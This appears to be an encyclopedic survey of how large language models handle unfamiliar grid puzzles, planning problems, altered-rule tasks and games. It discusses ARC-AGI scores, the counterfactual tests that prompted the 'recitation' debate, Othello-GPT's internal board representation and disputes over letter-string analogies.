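# How well large language models reason about unfamiliar spatial problems, rule-based puzzles and strategic games

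## What counts as a novel, non-linguistic task

A large language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text by predicting it one short piece at a time. Since 2019, researchers have tested such models on problems that need little language and no specialist knowledge, such as coloured-grid puzzles, mazes, mental rotation, board games with unusual rules, and small video games without instructions. These problems help to show whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced something close to its training material, which is hard to tell from fluent prose or working code on familiar subjects.

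For years, and well into 2026, models that wrote good code failed grid puzzles that untrained people solve. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence, in which models perform well on hard tasks but fail at tasks that look easy to people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). By September a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's unpublished games, and 99.9% under a set-up that kept its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many researchers had read the earlier failures as evidence that models recall more than they reason. A model can also fail because it misread the board, lost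 its earlier work or wrote a correct answer in the wrong form.

The tasks fall into three groups. Spatial tasks require reasoning about position and shape, such as working out how an L-shaped block looks after a quarter turn or finding a route across a town from a map. In rule-based tasks, the solver infers an unfamiliar rule from examples or applies one given in the instructions, such as a rule that draughts pieces can capture only backwards. Strategic tasks require planning against an opponent or over many moves. In Connect Four, for example, a player needs a move that builds a line and also blocks the opponent's reply. Many tests combine these types. A grid puzzle may require the solver to discover that the rule is rotation and then rotate the pattern.

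### How a puzzle reaches a language model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. An ordinary model starts its answer at once, but a reasoning model has had further training to write out a long chain of working first, so it can try a rule, check it against the examples and drop it if it fails. The amount of working varies widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one grid puzzle Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while its more deliberate variant, Gemini 3 Deep Think, used 138,000.

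A board must also be converted into tokens, and most tests write it as rows of digits in brackets, with one digit for each colour. OpenAI's models use about one token per cell, so a 30 by 30 grid becomes a sequence of about 900 tokens. Horizontally adjacent cells stay next to each other in that sequence, but vertically adjacent cells end up about 30 tokens apart, and the model has to infer from their positions that they share a column. Tests can instead send the board as an image, which a vision component converts into numerical codes.

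Whether a puzzle is presented as digits or as an image can decide the result. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 480 simple grid puzzles, with one attempt at each, medium reasoning effort and no tools. It solved 77.1% of them as digits and 5.6% as images. People, who worked from images, solved 73%. Digits can be the harder format for people. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows one puzzle in both forms, and the version in digits is far harder for a person to follow. Such puzzles can also be solved without language. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a standard vision network from scratch on grids drawn as pictures, and it scored 60.4% on the original ARC benchmark.

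"Non-linguistic" describes a task's content, regardless of the format in which the model receives it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its games were designed without letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The model still receives every frame as text.

### Chollet's argument about skill and intelligence

Much of this testing goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, in which the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objected to the long-standing practice of judging systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess or Go. He argued that developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by building in knowledge of the task by hand or by supplying unlimited training data. A high score then reflects that knowledge or data, and gives little indication of how the system would cope with a different task. Greg Kamradt, president of the nonprofit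 ARC Prize Foundation, made the same point in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, saying that a program that wins at chess cannot go and learn English.

Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula comes to this:

intelligence = average over tasks of: generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system's preparation already covers. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He defined these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real model, so the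 formula has served as a guide to designing tests.

One objection is that humans also owe their skill to evolution and years of childhood. Chollet's answer was to restrict the test to knowledge that all people share. These core knowledge priors include the notions that objects persist, move as wholes and obey simple physics, and that some things are agents with goals. They also include counting and comparing small quantities, and recognizing symmetry and the inside and outside of shapes. Chollet and colleagues say people typically acquire these priors before the age of four. If a task requires no other knowledge, a person and a machine start roughly equal in what it demands, but their experience still differs because a language model has trained on more text than anyone could read.

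A second, practical objection is that someone who wants working software has little reason to care how a model acquired its skill if the next job resembles the last. Chollet's measure matters when the next job is different. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes his three levels of generalisation, which differ in how far new tasks depart from earlier ones. Local generalisation handles new examples of a known kind, such as a new photograph of a cat. Broad generalisation handles situations the system's creator could not have foreseen, and extreme generalisation handles entirely new kinds of task. Here, a novel task is one whose rules or solution the model could not have met in training, so recall alone does not solve it. A puzzle can meet that condition and still be of a very familiar kind.

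Accuracy alone does not measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for Chollet's test, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet himself cautioned that the test did not quantify how much generalisation each puzzle demanded, and that nobody had yet established that a high score predicted ability outside the test.

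### The ARC format and a worked example

Chollet published his argument with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows usually about three pairs of grids, in which some rule turns the input into the output. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must then produce the whole output for a new input, including its size. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though the official rules allow two attempts. No two tasks share the same logic. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that people take about 30 seconds per task on average.

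Here is a small task made up in that format. In the first example, the input shows an orange square and a single red cell on a black background, and the output shows the orange square alone. In the second, a yellow rectangle and a single blue cell become the yellow rectangle alone. The same grids as digits, with 0 for black, look like this:

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
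input      output       input      output       input
2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      4 4 4 0    4 4 4 0      0 0 0 7
0 0 7 7    0 0 7 7      4 4 4 0    4 4 4 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 7 7    0 0 7 7      0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      3 3 0 0
```

A person will probably say that the large shape stays and the small one goes. In the test grid, that leaves the green square, the block of 3s. But keeping the shape with the higher number fits both examples equally well, since 7 is more than 2 and 4 is more than 1. In the test grid, this second rule deletes the green square and leaves one orange cell in the corner, which counts as a failure. Someone looking at colours would hardly think of this rule, because orange is not "more" than red, but it is as available as the size rule to a system that receives digits.

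Real models have produced such rules. One puzzle in the study by Beger and colleagues required removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from digits, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number and removing the first two. That rule fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test. On another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the rarest values and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right. So a correct grid does not prove that the solver found the intended rule. When o3 worked from digits with programming tools, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or mistaken rule, against about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules people wrote.

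Calling the second rule "wrong" needs some care, because more than one rule can explain the examples in a typical ARC task. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a task on a grid three cells wide, where the position of a grey cell sets the colour of its row. Another research group had written a program for the same task that divides rows of any width into three regions. The program fits every example, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. A shared sense of which explanation is simplest singles out one answer, so an ARC score partly measures how closely a solver's sense of simplicity matches a human one.

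### Contamination, hidden test sets and human baselines

A task counts as novel only if the model has not seen it before. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. The usual defence is to keep the test items secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the ARC benchmarks, publishes some tasks for practice and withholds the rest. It scores commercial models on a semi-private set, which it sends to them through their providers' interfaces. Providers agree not to retain the data, but the foundation accepts that some leakage is possible. For its prize competition, it uses a fully private set that very few people can access.

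Keeping test tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but it protects less well against training on millions of similar puzzles, which a developer can generate automatically. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its working, which matches ARC's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. It does not show that hidden tasks leaked, since the published ones would be enough to teach the code. The paper's remedy is to make hidden tasks out of distribution, meaning different in kind from anything public.

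Another remedy is to keep making new tasks. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, could not rule out contamination for a set of puzzles that had been public since 2023, so they wrote a program that generates new ones and checked 1,600 of them by hand. They then released those 1,600, so future models may train on them too.

A score also needs a human baseline, which can be measured in several ways. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and together they solved every task. LeGris and colleagues' *H-ARC* (2024), a much larger study, found that the average person scored 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of 2025, the foundation tested about 400 people. Kamradt gave their average as 66%, although at least two people solved each task. "Humans solve 100%" therefore means that each task is within reach of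 some ordinary people. A model that scored 80% would fall short of that standard but comfortably beat the average person. The baseline also depends on age. *KiVA* (2024) tested 42 children aged three to five on visual analogies, and when ten more children tried a version meant for adults, none did better than chance.

### Four causes of a low score

Even on a clean test with a fair baseline, a model's failure could come from perception, memory, output format or reasoning. Researchers can tell these apart by changing one and holding the others constant.

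Wang and colleagues did this for perception by having a model describe each image separately in words, so that no hint of the rule could pass from one image to the next, and then having a model solve the puzzle with those descriptions available. Scores rose substantially on three sets of visual puzzles, and a weaker model given a stronger model's descriptions came close to the stronger model's own score. The researchers also used the models' written working to trace about 80% of failures to misread images. That figure probably makes the models' reasoning look better than it is, because the method assigns each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and a model that misread an image might also have reasoned badly afterwards. The improvement from the descriptions is better evidence that perception limited the scores. Beger and colleagues found something similar with o3. When it was shown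 puzzles as images and could use tools, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

Memory can matter more than anything else in a game of several hundred moves, though it hardly matters when the whole puzzle fits into one prompt. What a model remembers is controlled by the harness, the software that shows it the task and passes on its actions. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the official harness for ARC-AGI-3 discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When the reasoning was kept and the history summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the foundation's two scores for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this result.

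Answer format is the easiest cause of error to check. A model may infer the rule and still write a row one cell short. In the ConceptARC puzzles that Beger and colleagues used, most wrong answers were properly formed grids with the wrong contents. A small share were malformed, mainly when the model worked from images. *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 newer puzzles in the same style, scored answers both strictly and with allowance for slips, and the models it tested scored below people either way. So format explains little of the gap between models and people on small grids. But when an answer runs to thousands of moves, a model can run out of room to write it.

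The evidence about reasoning itself is less direct. Mondorf and colleagues kept the prompt and scoring the same and varied the concept behind the puzzle. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, averaged 63%, with 83% on puzzles about finding a centre, 40% on order and 33% on counting. Output format is very unlikely to explain these differences, though counting cells in a string of digits also depends partly on perception. Every model solved all ten test grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks, so a rule that worked on one grid often failed on another.

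In 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. Most often, the models failed because they observed something correctly but didn't derive a correct general rule from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. In other cases, the models mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted moves as a result. The harness the models played under may have contributed to these apparent faults of reasoning. OpenAI criticised that harness about two months later, and a player that loses its train of thought after each move would also struggle to turn observations into a rule.

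## 2019 to 2024: familiar puzzles with altered rules

Researchers can also separate reasoning from memory by taking a task that models do well, changing its rule without making it harder, and measuring how far the score falls. Adding in base 9, for example, takes the same steps as adding in base 10, but base-10 sums are far more common in training data. A model that has learned how to add should do about equally well at both. A large drop suggests that it relied on having seen the usual version. The recitation hypothesis holds that language models mostly reproduce answers and procedures from their training data. Most of these tests date from 2022 to 2024 and used models from GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1-preview, and newer models have since overturned several of the results.

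### Sums in base 9 and chess with swapped pieces

The broadest set of altered-rule tests came from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They paired eleven familiar tasks with altered versions and gave both to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2. One of the tasks was two-digit addition. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) illustrates it with the sum 27 + 62:

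```
Base 10                        Base 9
   27                             27
 + 62                           + 62
 ----                           ----
   89                            100

units: 7 + 2 = 9, write 9      units: 7 + 2 = 9, write 0, carry 1
tens:  2 + 6 = 8, write 8      nines: 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, write 0, carry 1
                               eighty-ones: write 1
```

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The only digits are 0 to 8, so a column that reaches nine carries one to the left. In base 10 the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, which is nine nines and so is written 100 in base 9. A system that recites base-10 addition gives 89, which is not a possible number in base 9 because it contains the digit 9. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which gave small models similar sums, reproduces a response that made this kind of mistake, giving 66 + 50 in base 7 as 116, the base-10 answer,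 instead of 146.

Wu and colleagues used 1,000 sums for each base. For the unusual bases they kept only sums whose base-10 answer would be wrong, so a model that always recited would score zero. They also checked that the model had understood the new rule. In base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one, such as 18, where the answer is 20. These are some of the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, when they asked it to think step by step:

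| Task | Change of rule | Familiar | Altered | Understanding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Judge whether a four-move chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a new rule | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Locate three objects from compass directions | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
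| Locate three objects from compass directions | The compass turns by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Work out what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |

GPT-4 correctly judged whether chess openings were legal 53.6% of the time, even though it could give the exact positions of the swapped pieces. Half of the openings were legal, so this is barely better than guessing. On the rotated compass, it scored below the roughly 17% expected from random placement, as would happen if it kept using the ordinary directions.

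Models also did better when the altered rule was a common one. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Closeness to base 10 does not explain the difference, because base 9 is closer than base 16. PaLM-2's score rose from 84% to 95% when north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from plotting software that flips the vertical axis.

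Nobody seems to have published base-9 or swapped-chess scores for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. Those models do well at longer arithmetic, so they could probably do two-digit sums in base 9 with little difficulty.

### Blocksworld under other names

Blocksworld is an old planning problem in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks of blocks into a required arrangement. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made it central to *PlanBench* (2022), a planning benchmark. Its main test set has 600 problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps.

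Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems as Blocksworld but replaces the names of actions and conditions with unrelated words. For instance, "feast" stands for taking one block off another. The solver is still told when each action is allowed and what it changes, but the words no longer suggest real blocks. An ordinary planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so it finds both versions equally hard. Base-9 addition is less closely matched to base-10 addition, because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average.

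*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, as of September 2024, the best ordinary language model on plain Blocksworld was Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, which scored 62.6%. No ordinary model reached 5% on the renamed version. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the strange words back into blocks raised its score only to 10%. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human baseline of 70% for finding the shortest plan in the plain version.

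Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. They worried that the renamed set, public since 2022, might have leaked into the model's training data, so they made a new version with random strings for names. o1-preview scored 37.3% on the new version, while earlier models had scored zero. The gap between plain and renamed problems also appeared in a second domain, transporting packages, where *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports scores of 94% and 52%.

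The model scored 23.6% on 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised only 27 as unsolvable and wrote full plans for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

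Renaming now makes much less difference to the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none when random strings replaced the names. GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random strings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, solved 245 and 231 respectively. The strongest conventional planner solved 234.

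Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that, even when random strings replaced the names in a problem, the model often recognised Blocksworld or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from the structure alone. It may then have used methods it had seen in training. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only 7 fewer problems out of 141 after the renaming, so recall of known puzzles does not explain most of its success.

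Scores on the original Mystery Blocksworld still vary widely. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, ran 50 problems three times, with GPT-5-mini judging the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3%. Across the benchmark's four planning sets, the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and GPT-5.4 about 28%. The larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at planning, so a setting such as the amount of reasoning allowed probably explains much of the difference.

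Older models still show the original effect. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) changed the words in the same 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model without special training for reasoning, solved 67.5% of the problems with no words changed, 47.5% with half changed and 40.0% with all changed. The sample is too small for each step to be reliable, but the overall decline is probably real. The model always attempted a plan, and its additional failures came from malformed or impossible actions.

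### Likely and unlikely answers

A task can also become harder for a language model when the rule stays the same but the answer becomes less ordinary. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a model trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

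GPT-4 did worse on two simple tasks when the correct answer was an unlikely sequence of words, which would make little difference to a person working with pencil and paper. The first task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The second task was reversing a list of words, where it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if not.

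The frequency of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 places, which some online communities use to hide spoilers and jokes, is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 gave a fluent but wrong answer of about the right length: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

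A year later, the group repeated some of these tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second. The gap returned when the tasks were harder, such as putting words that all began with "i" in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy also still depended heavily on the likelihood of the answer. On ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. These appear to be the latest published scores on the tests.

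### Longer calculations

Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, kept the rules as they were and tested models on problems that needed increasing numbers of steps. The tasks were multiplication, Einstein's puzzle (using clues to work out who lives in which house) and a dynamic programming problem (building a large answer out of smaller ones). They argued that models often match surface patterns instead of carrying out the whole calculation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model can learn from examples that a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 3 gives a product ending in 1, and get that digit right without multiplying the full numbers.

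They also argued that small errors accumulate. If a model goes wrong at each step with probability ε and rarely recovers, its chance of completing n steps correctly is roughly:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. This explains why scores can collapse on long problems, and it applies equally to people. Such a collapse is evidence of limited reliability, but it doesn't show whether a system reasons, because one that reasons but makes slips would show the same decline as one that matches patterns.

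The error rate varies between models. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. A system must make fewer than about one uncorrected error per 2,500 steps to have an even chance of producing a valid plan that long.

Multiplication scores now depend mostly on whether the model can write out its working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counts a product as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right, and GPT-5 scored 97.8% with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written working, most models multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time, but even frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication.

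Models' errors give some idea of how they do arithmetic. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared different sizes of Qwen2.5. The small versions did better on products that appeared often in training text, as the recitation hypothesis predicts. The larger versions had more trouble with carrying, and their wrong answers were more often out by exactly 10, 20 or another multiple of ten up to 100. People make the same mistakes in long multiplication. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found something similar when models added very long numbers and wrote only the answer. Bad carries and misaligned digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Such mistakes look more like a procedure going wrong than a failure to remember an answer.

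### From a lower score to "models recite"

Many researchers took the early drops as evidence that language models do not reason. Valmeekam and colleagues had argued that ordinary models work by "approximate retrieval", and the poor results of GPT-3 and GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 seemed to support this view. The argument from the drops depends on three assumptions: the altered task needs the same procedure, it is no harder, and the model understood the new rule. On these assumptions, a model with a general procedure would score about the same on both versions, so a much lower score on the altered one implies that the model's success on the familiar one came from memory.

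It is hard to guarantee that the original and altered versions of a task are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that base 11 has an extra digit and that base 9 produces longer sums, but these differences seem far too small to explain a fall of 60 points. Misunderstanding the rules cannot explain the whole fall either, because GPT-4 passed 90% of the comprehension checks in base 9 and all of them in chess. It is a more plausible explanation for weaker models such as Claude 1.3, which scored 0.9% in base 9 but also failed more than half of the checks.

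The weakest assumption is that a reasoner would do equally well on both versions, because people often don't. Someone who has just learned base 9 will add more slowly and make more mistakes in it than in base 10, and nobody would conclude that they had merely memorised addition. Wu and colleagues accepted that people might score lower under a time limit. They expected people to do well with enough time to think and revise, but did not test this themselves.

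Reasoning models, like people, put more effort into unfamiliar versions of a task. In McCoy and colleagues' later tests, o1-preview was almost equally accurate on the common and rare versions of the acronym task, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning when the planning problems had random names. By working for longer, models can avoid some of the loss of accuracy seen in earlier tests.

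The size of a drop in accuracy also helps show whether a model is reasoning or reciting. GPT-4 got 38.6% of Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums right, while a system that only recited would have scored zero. GPT-4 could therefore carry out the procedure at least some of the time, and 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 88.4%. Its score on the altered chess task gives no similar sign of reasoning, since guessing would have done nearly as well.

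Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that models used both memory and reasoning to decode shift ciphers step by step. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as it would if the models were counting through the alphabet and sometimes slipping, rather than only reciting from memory. But counting alone would not explain why accuracy jumped at 13, which takes the most counting but is also the most familiar shift. Accuracy was also higher when the answer was a likely phrase.

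Wu and colleagues similarly concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. The performance drops reported in 2023 are good evidence that models relied heavily on familiar material, but weak evidence that they did nothing else.

### Othello-GPT and its internal board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) looked inside a model to examine whether it keeps track of a situation or only continues familiar sequences, which scores cannot show directly. They trained a small GPT-type network on records of Othello, a board game in which players place discs to trap and turn over their opponent's discs. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without seeing the board or the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it has 25 million parameters, and over 99% of its predictions are legal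 moves.

The network might have managed this by learning which moves tend to follow which. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input and predict what is on each square. The probes could recover the board. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the internal activity to match a different position, as if a disc had changed colour. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is much stronger evidence that the network used the board position than the probe results alone, because a network that relied only on common move sequences would not be expected to respond in that way.

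Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes, which left some doubt about how much of the board information came from the network and how much from the probes. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black or white. With that coding, a linear probe can read the board, and simple vector arithmetic can change the network's representation of it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout.

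Researchers call this a world model, a term for any internal account of how an environment works that lets an agent predict what its actions will do. Othello-GPT shows that training on next-token prediction can produce one, so the training method alone is no reason to conclude that a model only repeats memorized text. The result is weaker evidence about GPT-4, because the Othello network learned a single game, and a model that tracks a board well under one set of rules could still fail under changed ones. GPT-4's near-random score on chess with swapped pieces suggests that it was not reliably tracking the board in that variant.

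### The dispute over letter strings

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string changes and applies the same change to another. If a b c becomes a b d, then i j k should become i j l. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as people, and took this as a sign that analogical reasoning had emerged in language models.

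In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same kind of problem with shuffled alphabets or with symbols in place of letters. For example, if the alphabet begins m c x q e t and m c x becomes m c q, then c x q should become c x e, because e now follows q. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet answers c x r.

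The 136 human participants did significantly better than any of the models, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that people generally coped with the new alphabets, while the GPT models struggled. Lewis and Mitchell also tested number grids with one missing entry. When they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom-right corner, people did about as well as before, but the models did worse.

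Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet also tests counting. A solver must find the letter one or two places later in an unfamiliar list, which language models did poorly. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code to do the counting, it performed at roughly the human level. Without code, it did about as badly as its critics had found.

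The two sides disagree about what counts as part of the task. Webb and colleagues treat the analogy as recognizing that "replace the last letter with its successor" carries over from one string to another, and finding the successor as a separate skill. Lewis and Mitchell had partly anticipated this objection by asking the models for the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. Accuracy was generally high, which makes counting errors a less likely explanation for failures on single-step problems. But many problems need several look-ups in a row, and some use steps of two, so occasional mistakes could still add up. The code experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in many of these problems. It also confirms that GPT-4, unlike people, could not reliably apply the rule without help.

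Recent scores on letter strings come from small models and the ordinary alphabet, so they do not show how today's frontier models would do with a shuffled one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on 500 prompts for each of two rules. With two examples in the prompt, both models largely solved problems in which the last letter moves one place forward, but had more difficulty when the first letter moves one place back. On the second rule, one model, a version of Google's Gemma, always copied the unchanged third letter correctly but got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time.

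## Late 2024 to early 2026: reasoning models and static grid puzzles

For four years, results on ARC-AGI-1 gave the recitation hypothesis some of its best support. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, GPT-4 solved almost none, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that ordinary language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, so greater size alone was clearly not enough to solve the puzzles. Much smaller specialist programs did better. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, scored 20% with a program that tried out combinations of simple grid operations. The best score was still about 34% in early 2024, and then the team MindsAI reached 55.5% in that year's contest.

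### o3 in December 2024

On 20 December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for a preview version of o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on the 100 puzzles of the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The model made 6 attempts per puzzle in 1.3 minutes in the lower-compute setting, and 1,024 attempts in 13.8 minutes in the higher-compute one. Each attempt used roughly 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

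Estimates of the o3 preview's cost depend on the prices assumed, because OpenAI later released a different version of o3. Using the rates for a later model, o3-pro, ARC Prize puts the preview at about $27 per puzzle in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the other. Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper gives $200 and $20,000. People solved puzzles of the same kind for roughly $5 each.

Chollet explained the jump by describing a language model as a huge store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model applies it to the input. This works when the store holds a close match, but fails when a puzzle needs several programs combined in a new way. In his account, o3 combined programs while it worked on a puzzle. It wrote out possible step-by-step solutions, backed out of those that went wrong and tried others, so that each chain of steps became a new program for that puzzle. He said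 the details were speculative, including his guess that a second model judged the candidate solutions. He also thought the method had a weakness, because a plan in plain English can't be run like code. The system has to rely on a judgement of whether the plan works, and that judgement may be wrong on unfamiliar material.

Other reasoning models also scored far above GPT-4o, so the o3 result was probably not a fluke. By May 2025, o1-pro had scored 23.3% on the semi-private set at low effort, Claude 3.7 had scored 21.2%, and o3-mini had scored 34.5% at high effort.

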